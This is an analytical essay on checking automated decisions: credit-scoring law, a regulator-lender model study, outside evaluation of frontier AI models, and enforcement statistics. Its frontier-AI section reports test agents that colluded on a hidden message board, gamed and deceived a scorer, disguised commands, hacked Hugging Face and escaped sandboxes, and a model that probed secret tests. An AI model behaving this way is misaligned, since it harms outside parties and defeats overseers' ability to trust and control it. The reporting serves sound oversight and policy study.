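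Austria's highest administrative court has made it harder to get an explanation. In April 2021, a man asked a credit agency what data it held about him. A mail-order company had looked up his score two years earlier, and it could automatically refuse to let customers with poor scores pay by invoice or in instalments. The data protection authority and the Federal Administrative Court both ruled that the agency owed him an explanation. The agency appealed, mocking the idea that contributing "somehow, somewhere, sometime" to an automated decision was enough. In June 2026, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) overturned the lower court's judgment because that court had not established that anyone had made an automated decision about him.

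The GDPR supports this reading, since the right to an explanation concerns automated decisions and not every score in a database. But people often ask for an explanation because they suspect a computer has refused them something, and now they can't get one until someone establishes that it did. The mail-order company is the most likely to know, and an authority or court can ask it. By June 2026, however, more than seven years had passed since it looked up the man's score, so it may no longer have the records.

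The law may change again, because a national court has sent the CJEU further questions about automated credit scoring (Kellner and Legath, *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)*, December 2025).

### When the regulator cannot take in the whole model

An authority that obtains a lender's model still has to understand it. A modern credit model may use hundreds of variables in thousands of combinations, and a regulator might be no more able than an applicant to follow them all. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) ask what a regulator in this position should do.

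They model the problem as a game between a lender and a regulator who want somewhat different things. The lender wants to predict repayment as accurately as possible. The regulator may also want to reduce the gap between ethnic groups, or to be sure that the model will work in a recession. The regulator can see only a short description of the lender's model, which shows how the scores vary with a few chosen variables. A linear regression produces this description by finding the weights for those variables that best reproduce the scores. The regulator can then require the weights to take particular values. The lender complies, but does as it likes with everything the description leaves out:

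score = regulator's weights × described variables + lender's own remainder

The alternative is to ban complex models and make lenders use only a few variables. The regulator would then understand and control the whole model, but the predictions would be less accurate. Let L be the score the lender would ideally give an applicant and R the score the regulator would ideally give. Under the model's assumptions, the regulator does better by allowing complexity when:

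average of (L − R − best short description of L − R)² < average of (R − best short description of R)²

The left side is the part of the disagreement between the regulator and the lender that a short description misses, and the right side is the accuracy the regulator gives up by insisting on a simple model. A regulator may therefore not need to understand a model in full if it can briefly describe where its aims differ from the lender's.

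It matters which variables the regulator asks about. Many tools for explaining models pick out the variables that most affect the model's behaviour on average, and these may be unrelated to the regulator's concern. Blattner and colleagues give the example of a home-equity line of credit, which lets people borrow against their house. In normal times, having one might suggest that a borrower will repay, but in a recession it might suggest that she won't. A regulator worried about recessions would want the model to count it against her.

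Some invented figures show how an average description can miss this. Suppose that half of all applicants have defaulted before, that one in ten has a home-equity line, and that the two are unrelated. The lender's model lowers the predicted chance of repayment by 20 percentage points for a past default and raises it by 20 points for a home-equity line. Each factor's contribution to the variation in scores is the square of its effect multiplied by the share of people who have it and the share who don't:

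past default: 0.2² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0100

home-equity line: 0.2² × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0036

Past defaults account for about 74 per cent of the variation, so a regulator who asked for the single most informative variable would be told about past defaults, which the lender and the regulator already agree on. The regulator would have an accurate summary of most of the model but learn nothing about the part that could cause trouble.

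Blattner and colleagues show that the regulator should instead ask about the variables that best predict where it disagrees with the lender. If it suspects ethnic discrimination, it should ask about the variables that best indicate an applicant's ethnic group, even if they predict repayment poorly.

### What the lending data showed

The researchers tested this on about 300,000 American credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They trained models on four-fifths of the files to predict from 518 variables whether the borrower would default within two years, and tested them on the rest. The models did not use ethnicity, which the researchers had inferred from names and addresses. They then simulated a lender that approved everyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85 per cent. The short descriptions and the simple models each used five variables.

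| Model | Gap in approval rates between majority and minority applicants (percentage points) | Prediction error (mean squared) |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no restriction | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.00 | 0.1142 |
| Complex, with limits based on an average description | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, with limits based on a targeted description | 0.04 | 0.1031 |

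Both kinds of regulated complex model were more accurate than the simple ones and treated the two groups more equally. This is evidence against de Laat's preference for models that people can interpret, at least where a regulator can impose such limits. Lenders would still have a reason to resist the limits, because their predictions would be less accurate than without them.

Targeting helps, but less than the theory might suggest. The average description already removed about four-fifths of the gap in approvals. In a second test, where the regulator cared about the model's performance in a recession, the targeted description reduced the error there only from 0.1564 to 0.1555. The gap in approvals also depends on the 85 per cent threshold. Even with the targeted limits, the average predicted chance of repayment was about four percentage points higher for the majority, so a lender with a different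 threshold might approve the groups at different rates.

Everyone in the discrimination test had already obtained a credit card. The results are therefore little evidence about applicants whom lenders had turned away, who may have the most reason to complain.

A real regulator would also find this harder than the researchers did. To set the weights, they built the regulator's ideal model themselves, from the same credit files as the lender's model. An authority would need similar data and staff who could do the same work. It would also need to know what kind of misconduct to look for, since a targeted description can miss a fault that nobody suspects. If many refused applicants learned from their explanations that their address had counted against them, and complained, the authority would have a reason to ask the agency about address in particular.

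The authority would also have to make sure that it was examining the model in use. In CK's case, the agency's information indicated a very good credit standing, but the agency's assessment led to a refusal. A regulator who studied only the calculation behind that information would have found nothing wrong.

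## Outside evaluation of the most capable AI models

European data protection authorities can demand a credit agency's formula but may struggle to understand it. With the most capable AI models, known to specialists as frontier models, the main difficulty is access rather than expertise. Many of the people best able to test these models work for small private organisations that have no legal right to examine them, so they depend on the developers' permission.

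OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) run their models as agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Anyone can question a released model, but outsiders can't see unreleased models, training records or what agents do inside a company, where one of the most serious failures of 2026 began.

### Who can demand access and who has to ask

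The EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has the clearest legal powers. Under the AI Act, it can require developers of general-purpose models to supply documents. If the documents don't show whether a developer is complying, or if the office suspects a large-scale risk to the public, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for the source code and call on the developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

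California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but it does not require them to admit an independent auditor. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's attempt to satisfy both this law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the case reaches disclosure, the state could obtain unpublished internal documents and sworn testimony that no private evaluator can demand.

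Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies with technical staff, but they test models by agreement with the developers and cannot insist on access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with them as voluntary.

Private evaluators have even less recourse if a company refuses them access. The best known is Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This was more access than the public had ever had, but any of the four companies could have refused, and METR could not have produced a similar assessment of a company that did.

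### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigate on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

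In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to break in. As proof, the agent has to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. But ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into through the intended weakness. Agents given these impossible tasks began to look for ways to cheat.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. But they all installed software from the same internal store, and some noticed traces of other agents there. On 8 July, one agent set up a message board by creating folders in the store. About 1,200 agents found it, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

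Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They believed the scoring system would also read the record of their work and disqualify anyone who had obtained the flag in the wrong way, though as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check. So instead of simply submitting the flag, they divided up the job of deceiving the scorer. Some tried to replace the target software with an easier version, while others tried to alter the records or the scoring itself. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the scorer worked.

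An outsider might have discovered that someone had broken into Hugging Face, but to find out why, an investigator needed the agents' messages and the reasoning they wrote down as they worked. These records showed that agents joined the attack although they recognised that it was outside their task. The records also needed checking, because about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained commands that agents had successfully disguised as different ones, though METR found only small experiments of this kind.

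According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, five days after the attack began, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. By then, the agents had been using their message board for 12 days. METR's team arrived on 29 July and published its report on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack.

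The trigger was therefore that the victim noticed the break-in and disclosed it publicly. A smaller organisation might have done neither. ITPro reports that the affair led to a wave of similar admissions, including one that agents had hacked an Australian government website. OpenAI staff also told METR that the models involved had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May.

### What OpenAI left out of the investigation

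OpenAI chose the period that METR could investigate, 26 June to 13 July. This left out the following week, when agents broke into OpenAI's own systems. METR's scope also excluded OpenAI's own investigation and the changes the company planned. METR could therefore describe in detail what the agents did, but could not judge whether OpenAI should have caught them sooner or was now doing enough to stop them. Investigators of a plane crash would want to examine how the operator acted, as well as how the plane performed.

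Within those limits, OpenAI was generous. It had planned a two-day visit for METR and first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of intrusion. When METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which overlapped with the first set. METR then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to a transcript. From this it estimated that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the message board.

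This supports the voluntary approach, because OpenAI's researchers volunteered help that a company defending itself against a regulator might have withheld. But METR got the better data only because OpenAI agreed to a second and third visit. If the company had stopped after two days, METR could have complained about the gaps but would have had no way to fill them.

According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a thorough investigation would require running the models involved to try to reproduce the behaviour, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff, and searching the training data for similar incidents. Investigators could learn more by removing part of the training data and seeing whether the behaviour changed. This would be a far bigger job than reading logs, and only the developer has the material for it.

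### Three measurements of one model

Evaluators need a reliable way to measure a model's ability as well as good access to the model. METR estimates ability from a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds at about half the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours.

When METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one case, it hid code in its draft answers to find out what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

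The way cheating is counted can change a model's estimated time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30 per cent, so its time horizon must be shorter than these tasks. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 per cent and the time horizon must be longer. Leaving out the four cheating attempts gives three successes in six, or 50 per cent, so the time horizon equals the length of these tasks.

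On GPT-5.6 Sol, these choices produced very different answers:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The top of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares METR to someone who weighs 130 pounds barefoot and over 3,000 in boots, and who would rightly conclude that the scale was faulty. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

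METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, partly because of the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly because of other test scores OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well have been right, but it was less independent than a reader might assume from the word "external". Hardwig's warning about chains of deference applies here, since anyone who trusted METR on this point was also trusting OpenAI's figures.

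METR's judgement of the model's character was even harder to interpret. METR found the visible cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported bad behaviour and would probably notice worse. METR said it might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. It thought that tests shortly before release could not show whether such a model was safer or just better at hiding misbehaviour, and that finding out would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

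Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) notes, based on joint work with OpenAI, that models may behave differently when they detect a test.

The amount of material is also a problem. There were over a thousand Hugging Face transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the fragments of text that models process), and three people could not read them all in six days. METR gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages that the team could only partly check. The agents made mistakes that METR did not notice for some time.

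These analysts were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on. One analyst summarised an episode in which an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, but the summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR saw no sign that its analysts had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had. A court would be unlikely to let a suspect's colleague prepare the evidence, but the investigators could not have finished without the analysts' help.

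Evaluators do not expect the work to become easier. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, also at METR, wrote that the model capabilities relevant to AI R&D were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

### A finding without most of its evidence

METR had much better access at Anthropic. From mid-August to late October 2026, it studied how much the company's own AI was speeding up the development of new models. If each model helps to build the next, risks could grow faster than anyone can prepare for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and interviews with staff.

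METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of a general index of AI ability had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used the best internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive. Progress was only about twice as fast, so they may have overestimated the benefit, or faster individual work may speed up the whole company much less.

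Few people outside Anthropic could have discovered any of this, because the models responsible were unreleased. Anthropic also redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to say so, and to say when a finding depended on something it could not publish. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes the redactions more serious because other experts might have read it differently.

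Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give others a "roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is serious, because publishing evidence of a danger might make it worse. But it is also convenient for a company with competitors, and readers can't tell how many of the redactions it justifies. Anthropic decided for itself what to withhold, whereas a European credit agency that claims trade secrecy has to leave the decision to an authority or court.

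The assessment nevertheless corrected what the public had been told. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in August, in its public risk report, that the speed-up from AI was considerable but less than a factor of two. In a private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and said the figure might plausibly be higher than two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was therefore accurate on that indicator, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

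In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR also said that the public report understated the acceleration of AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The timing was awkward for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month.

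Such reviews can lead a developer to correct its claims. After METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in the spring, it expected the company to revise the public version in line with their discussions. This remedy is modest, but it gives the public a more accurate document.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same kind of access.

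Anthropic began first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that a METR team had started work. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it would let evaluators see the material and report their conclusions. This is close to the simplest form of the reliance argument. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company has no veto over their reports.

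OpenAI followed a month later with narrower terms. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations. Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. In a six-week pilot, Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

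The agreements that evaluators have worked under in 2026 differ in what they could see and in what they could publish:

| Work | Main access | What the developer could keep out of the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model and its written reasoning, by remote connection | Conclusions about risk, if they depended on non-public information |
| METR on Hugging Face, July to August | Agents' messages and transcripts, nine researchers | Any non-public information except the scope and terms of the work |
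| METR on Anthropic's acceleration, August to October | Internal data, staff interviews | Any non-public information, though METR could say that it was missing |
| METR inside Anthropic, announced October | Systems like those of the company's own risk assessors | Limited categories, such as customer data and some details of model design |
| Apollo inside OpenAI, announced November | Agreed models and data, approved staff | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because it was unfavourable |

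In June, METR warned readers not to rely on its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as formal oversight, because OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the text. METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result. By October, METR could publish its findings about Anthropic without asking for approval first.

The details of an agreement can still limit what outside evaluators learn and publish. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the six will spend four months inside OpenAI and can talk only to staff the company has approved, although they can suggest names. If an employee tells them something important, they can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it in some other way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's explanation that it may at least tell readers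 when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, doubts that this access resembles an employee's. She says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read internal staff messages. She values interviews because employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

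Mowshowitz takes a position between the two. He is glad OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody was forcing it to, but says the programme does not meet Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

Employees may hesitate to talk even where the rules allow it. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputes their account, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and that fear could keep information from evaluators whatever the reason for the dismissals. Boeing's safety representatives reported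 a similar worry.

### Money, friendships and mistakes by the testers

METR relies on donations and does not accept payment for evaluations, so a developer can't reward a mild report with a fee. It does accept free use of the models, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth in the Hugging Face investigation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators still lack a viable way to fund their work. The interview appears in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, Formosa Deportiva's copy of the CNBC report.

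Evaluators' dependence on companies for access may matter more than their dependence on them for fees. METR says it needs good working relationships with companies. While writing about Hugging Face, it knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and this affected some of its drafting and redaction choices. METR stands by its conclusions. Few auditors would have disclosed such choices, but readers still cannot check where they made a difference.

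Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR fails as a check partly because its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and work in the same building as some of them. Gyges says an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it.

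In its November reports, shortly before Anthropic was due to sell its shares, METR told readers that the company's public account had understated an important trend, so friendships had not kept METR quiet. The objection about authority still stands, because Anthropic can end the arrangement and METR can't stop the company from releasing or using a model. The bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison, however, act for a regulator that can give the bank orders.

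The small number of evaluators is also a fair worry. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time just keeping up with its documents. He would still rather have them there than not. John Strand, who runs another security firm, welcomes the arrangement more warmly. He argues that models going rogue would hurt a company's business, which gives the company its own reason to want oversight. That is true, but commercial reasons are not always enough, since Boeing had them too and still sold an aircraft that crashed.

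Evaluators can cause accidents too. OpenAI reported two sets of tests in which its models reached the public internet. In one, Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately connected its tests to the internet so that agents could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. To measure what the models could do, it had also removed the filters that block dangerous hacking requests from the public. In the other, Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, had meant to keep its exercises isolated, but the models reached the internet anyway.

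A tester in Irregular's position has a different conflict of interest from METR's. It might want to play down its own mistake, and its client might prefer to blame the set-up rather than the model, so somebody else would have to examine both the set-up and the model. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that developers can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their testing environments, and that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to solve this. Whoever approves an evaluator should therefore ask how it contains the models as well as how well it measures them.

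### Pledges and laws on auditing

In late September 2026, leading American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and President Donald Trump has praised the industry's "self-policing". CNBC reported that the accord did not specify who should pay the evaluators, how much they should see or whom they should report to. OpenAI presents its November programme as support for its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz thinks this may be true, though he considers the programme weaker than what Altman had promised. If so, a company can satisfy the accord without giving outside evaluators the same access as an employee.

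Two California bills introduced in 2025 took different approaches. SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some claims for injury or damage. That defence would have given developers a strong reason to seek an audit, but it might also have encouraged them to choose the most lenient certifier, which is how privacy seals such as TrustE's lost their value. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct. It addressed auditors' reliability but would not by itself have required any frontier developer to admit an auditor.

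Supporters of voluntary arrangements can point to how quickly they have developed. In a few months, evaluators went from testing models remotely to working in developers' offices. Nobody yet knows which kinds of access are most useful, and METR saw value in trying out methods before anyone turned them into formal oversight. A law that fixed the procedure too early might have required more of the short pre-release tests that METR now finds inadequate.

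The case for a legal duty is strongest after a serious incident, because a developer that has just lost control of its agents has the most reason to limit an investigation. In July, OpenAI decided which dates and questions METR could examine. A law could instead require a company to preserve its records and admit investigators who choose their own questions, and it could protect employees who talk to them. These rules would leave evaluators free to change their tests as models change.

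The EU's AI Office can already appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses them. If appointed, METR or Apollo could examine a company that had not invited them. But the office would have to check experts for conflicts of interest, and many of the people who can do this work depend on the same developers' goodwill for the rest of their research.

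## How often regulators check and how well judges can judge

People know about Horizon and Robodebt because checking failed for years and somebody eventually exposed the failure. Such cases show how checking can fail, but not how often it does. They leave out most successes, since a regulator that quietly persuades a lender to correct its scoring rules seldom makes the news, and this makes checking bodies look worse than they are. They also leave out errors that nobody has discovered, which makes those bodies look better than they are. Nobody can tell from these cases alone which omission matters more.

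Aviation largely avoids this problem because airlines count every flight as well as every crash. To get a comparable rate for loan refusals or welfare debts, researchers would have to randomly sample decisions, have competent people re-examine each one, and find out what happened to those that were wrong.

### From a wrong decision to a corrected one

A study like this would follow wrong decisions through four stages. Someone has to notice the error and complain, and then the checking body has to examine the complaint and get the decision corrected. Suppose that lenders wrongly refuse 10,000 loans in a year. The shares below are invented, and each one applies only to the cases left from the row above:

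| Stage | Share that gets through | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant notices that something is wrong | 40% | 4,000 |
| Applicant complains | 25% | 1,000 |
| Regulator examines the decision itself | 50% | 500 |
| Lender corrects the decision | 60% | 300 |

0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.03

Only 3 per cent of the wrong refusals are corrected, but the regulator could still truthfully announce that it had corrected 60 per cent of the cases it examined.

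If better explanations helped twice as many applicants notice errors, the regulator would receive 2,000 justified complaints instead of 1,000. Corrections would also double, but only if the regulator could examine twice as many cases. If it had only enough staff to examine 500, it would still correct 300 refusals, and its queue would be longer.

An audit can find a fault even if nobody has noticed it or complained. Suppose 20 lenders each made 500 of the 10,000 refusals. If the regulator audits two of them, finds the fault at one and makes that lender reopen every affected application, the audits correct 500 refusals, more than all the complaints did.

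### Complaints, staff and delays in Europe

Europe's data protection authorities deal with automated decisions along with many other matters, such as marketing calls and stolen data. *GDPR in Practice* (Riehle, 2024) reports that researchers for a 2024 study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) held 70 interviews with representatives of these authorities in all 27 member states. Most authorities have too few staff and too little money to handle large numbers of complaints and a growing workload, according to FRA's *Lack of resources undermine EU data protection enforcement*. The interviewees had an interest in reporting shortages because they would like larger budgets.

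Complaints have risen since. 2025 was a record year for many authorities, according to MLex's *EU privacy watchdogs tackle surge in AI-driven GDPR complaints*. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, received 2,725 complaints that year, almost five times as many as in 2024. Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints* (2026) says he linked the increase to the growing use of automated and AI-based tools. Many of the complaints concerned companies and national authorities, which he does not supervise, and most were inadmissible. His staff still have to read a complaint before they reject it, which leaves less time for the valid ones.

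The Austrian data protection authority should decide complaints within six months, but *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU*, from the privacy group noyb, says it often takes three years or more, even in trivial cases. Noyb brings many of these complaints and campaigns for faster enforcement, so its experience may not be typical.

In August 2020, noyb filed 101 complaints across Europe about websites that sent visitors' data to Google or Facebook in the United States. Three years later, 73 were still pending, according to noyb's *101 complaints overview* (2023). The authorities had decided 13, of which noyb won nine outright and lost one. They had stopped investigating another 10 without ruling on whether the transfers were lawful, mostly because the website no longer used the Google or Facebook tool.

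### Whether fines are a good measure

Between 2018 and 2023, 1.3 per cent of the cases before these authorities ended in a fine, according to noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025). The figure includes investigations that the authorities started themselves. In 2022, Spain's authority received 15,128 complaints and issued 378 fines, or one for every 40 complaints. The contrast noyb draws with the 3.7 million speeding tickets issued in most of Spain that year is weak, because a complaint, unlike a speed camera's record, only alleges an offence.

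The national authorities coordinate their work through the European Data Protection Board, whose annual report, EDPB (2026), lists their fines for 2025. There were 2,161, worth about €1.15 billion in total, and France and Ireland accounted for almost nine-tenths of the money. Setting these figures beside noyb's shows how little the share of cases ending in a fine reveals:

| Country | Cases ending in a fine, 2018–2023 | Number of fines, 2025 | Average fine, 2025 |
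|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 6.84% | 542 | €865 |
| Bulgaria | 4.19% | 81 | €9,700 |
| Ireland | 0.26% | 4 | €133 million |
| France | 0.10% | 84 | €5.8 million |
| Netherlands | 0.03% | 4 | €301,000 |

Slovakia looks like Europe's strictest enforcer in the first column but one of its mildest in the last. Ireland imposed only four fines, but one of them, €530 million against TikTok for sending Europeans' data to China, involved users across the continent.

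Compliance Week's *'Measured approach' or light-handed GPDR?* says that some authorities that seldom impose fines, including the Dutch and Estonian ones, prefer to guide companies towards complying and keep fines for demonstrable harm or egregious breaches. Authorities can also issue orders instead of fines. In 2025, for example, Austria's authority ordered Microsoft to give someone access to their data in a case about school software.

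Regulators can sometimes change a company's plans with an informal request. When Meta told the Irish regulator in March 2024 that it planned to train an AI model on public Facebook and Instagram posts, the regulator asked it to pause, and Meta later made improvements, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Are data protection fines effective?* A count of fines would not include this request, even though it affected far more people than a typical fine does.

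This reply is reasonable, but it makes poor performance hard to detect, because an authority that does nothing and one that quietly persuades companies to comply will both report few fines. In a survey by noyb, 67.4 per cent of data protection professionals said a fine against their own company would push its decision-makers towards complying. That is an opinion about what works, from people who may want more influence with their managers. A better test would be to compare how companies behaved before and after a fine, an order or a warning.

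The dispute over resources has the same difficulty. The group points out that the Dutch authority's budget grew by 62 per cent in four years without a significant increase in fines. But if the authority spent the money on guidance, one would not expect more fines. Only evidence about companies' conduct could show whether the public got good value.

A fine also does not remedy the harm to the person who complained. In 2025, Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 after its software rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit ratings and the company did not adequately explain why when they asked. The money goes to the state rather than to those customers.

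In 2025, 32 data protection authorities questioned organisations, without waiting for complaints, about how they handled requests to delete personal data. They received replies from 764 organisations, or about 24 per authority, on a subject that has little to do with whether automated decisions are sound. To improve technical skills, the European Data Protection Board has commissioned guidance on testing algorithms for bias, and in October 2025 it held a training event on AI and AI auditing for 50 people from 24 countries. That is about two people per country, which is a useful start but too few to examine many credit models.

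### How many refusals lead to an appeal

American health insurance has better figures on how often people challenge decisions. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and some disabled Americans, lets people get their cover through a private insurer under an option called Medicare Advantage. The insurer must approve certain treatments before it will pay for them, a step called prior authorization.

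The latest figures come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that insurers refused 4.1 million requests at least in part, or 7.7 per cent. Only 11.5 per cent of the refusals led to an appeal, but 80.7 per cent of the appeals succeeded at least in part. The share of all refusals that an appeal overturned was therefore:

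0.115 × 0.807 ≈ 9 per cent

That is about 380,000 refusals. Another 3.6 million stood because nobody appealed, and we don't know how many of those were wrong. If they were as likely to be wrong as the appealed ones, the number would be about 2.9 million. But patients and doctors probably appeal when they have a strong case. If the unappealed refusals were only a tenth as likely to be wrong, the number would be about 290,000. An independent review of a random sample could narrow this range in a way that counting appeals cannot.

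A successful appeal also doesn't prove that the insurer made a mistake. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. The insurer itself decides these first appeals, so they show how often it reverses its own decisions rather than how often an independent body disagrees with it.

Appeal results vary widely between insurers. Members of Kaiser, which mostly runs its own hospitals, appealed 1.6 per cent of refusals and won 51 per cent of those appeals, while Centene reversed 95.5 per cent of the refusals its members appealed. In traditional Medicare, where the government requires prior authorization for far fewer services, only 28.7 per cent of appeals succeeded in 2022. Appealing only the best cases therefore does not always lead to a high success rate.

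KFF says that some insurers use AI to review requests, but the figures combine automated refusals with those made by people, so they can't show whether software wrongly refuses treatment more often than a doctor or clerk would. In a pilot this year, insurers began reporting more detailed data, broken down by plan and type of service, and the government expects to extend the requirement to all plans in 2027. Comparing software with people would also require data on how the insurer reached each decision.

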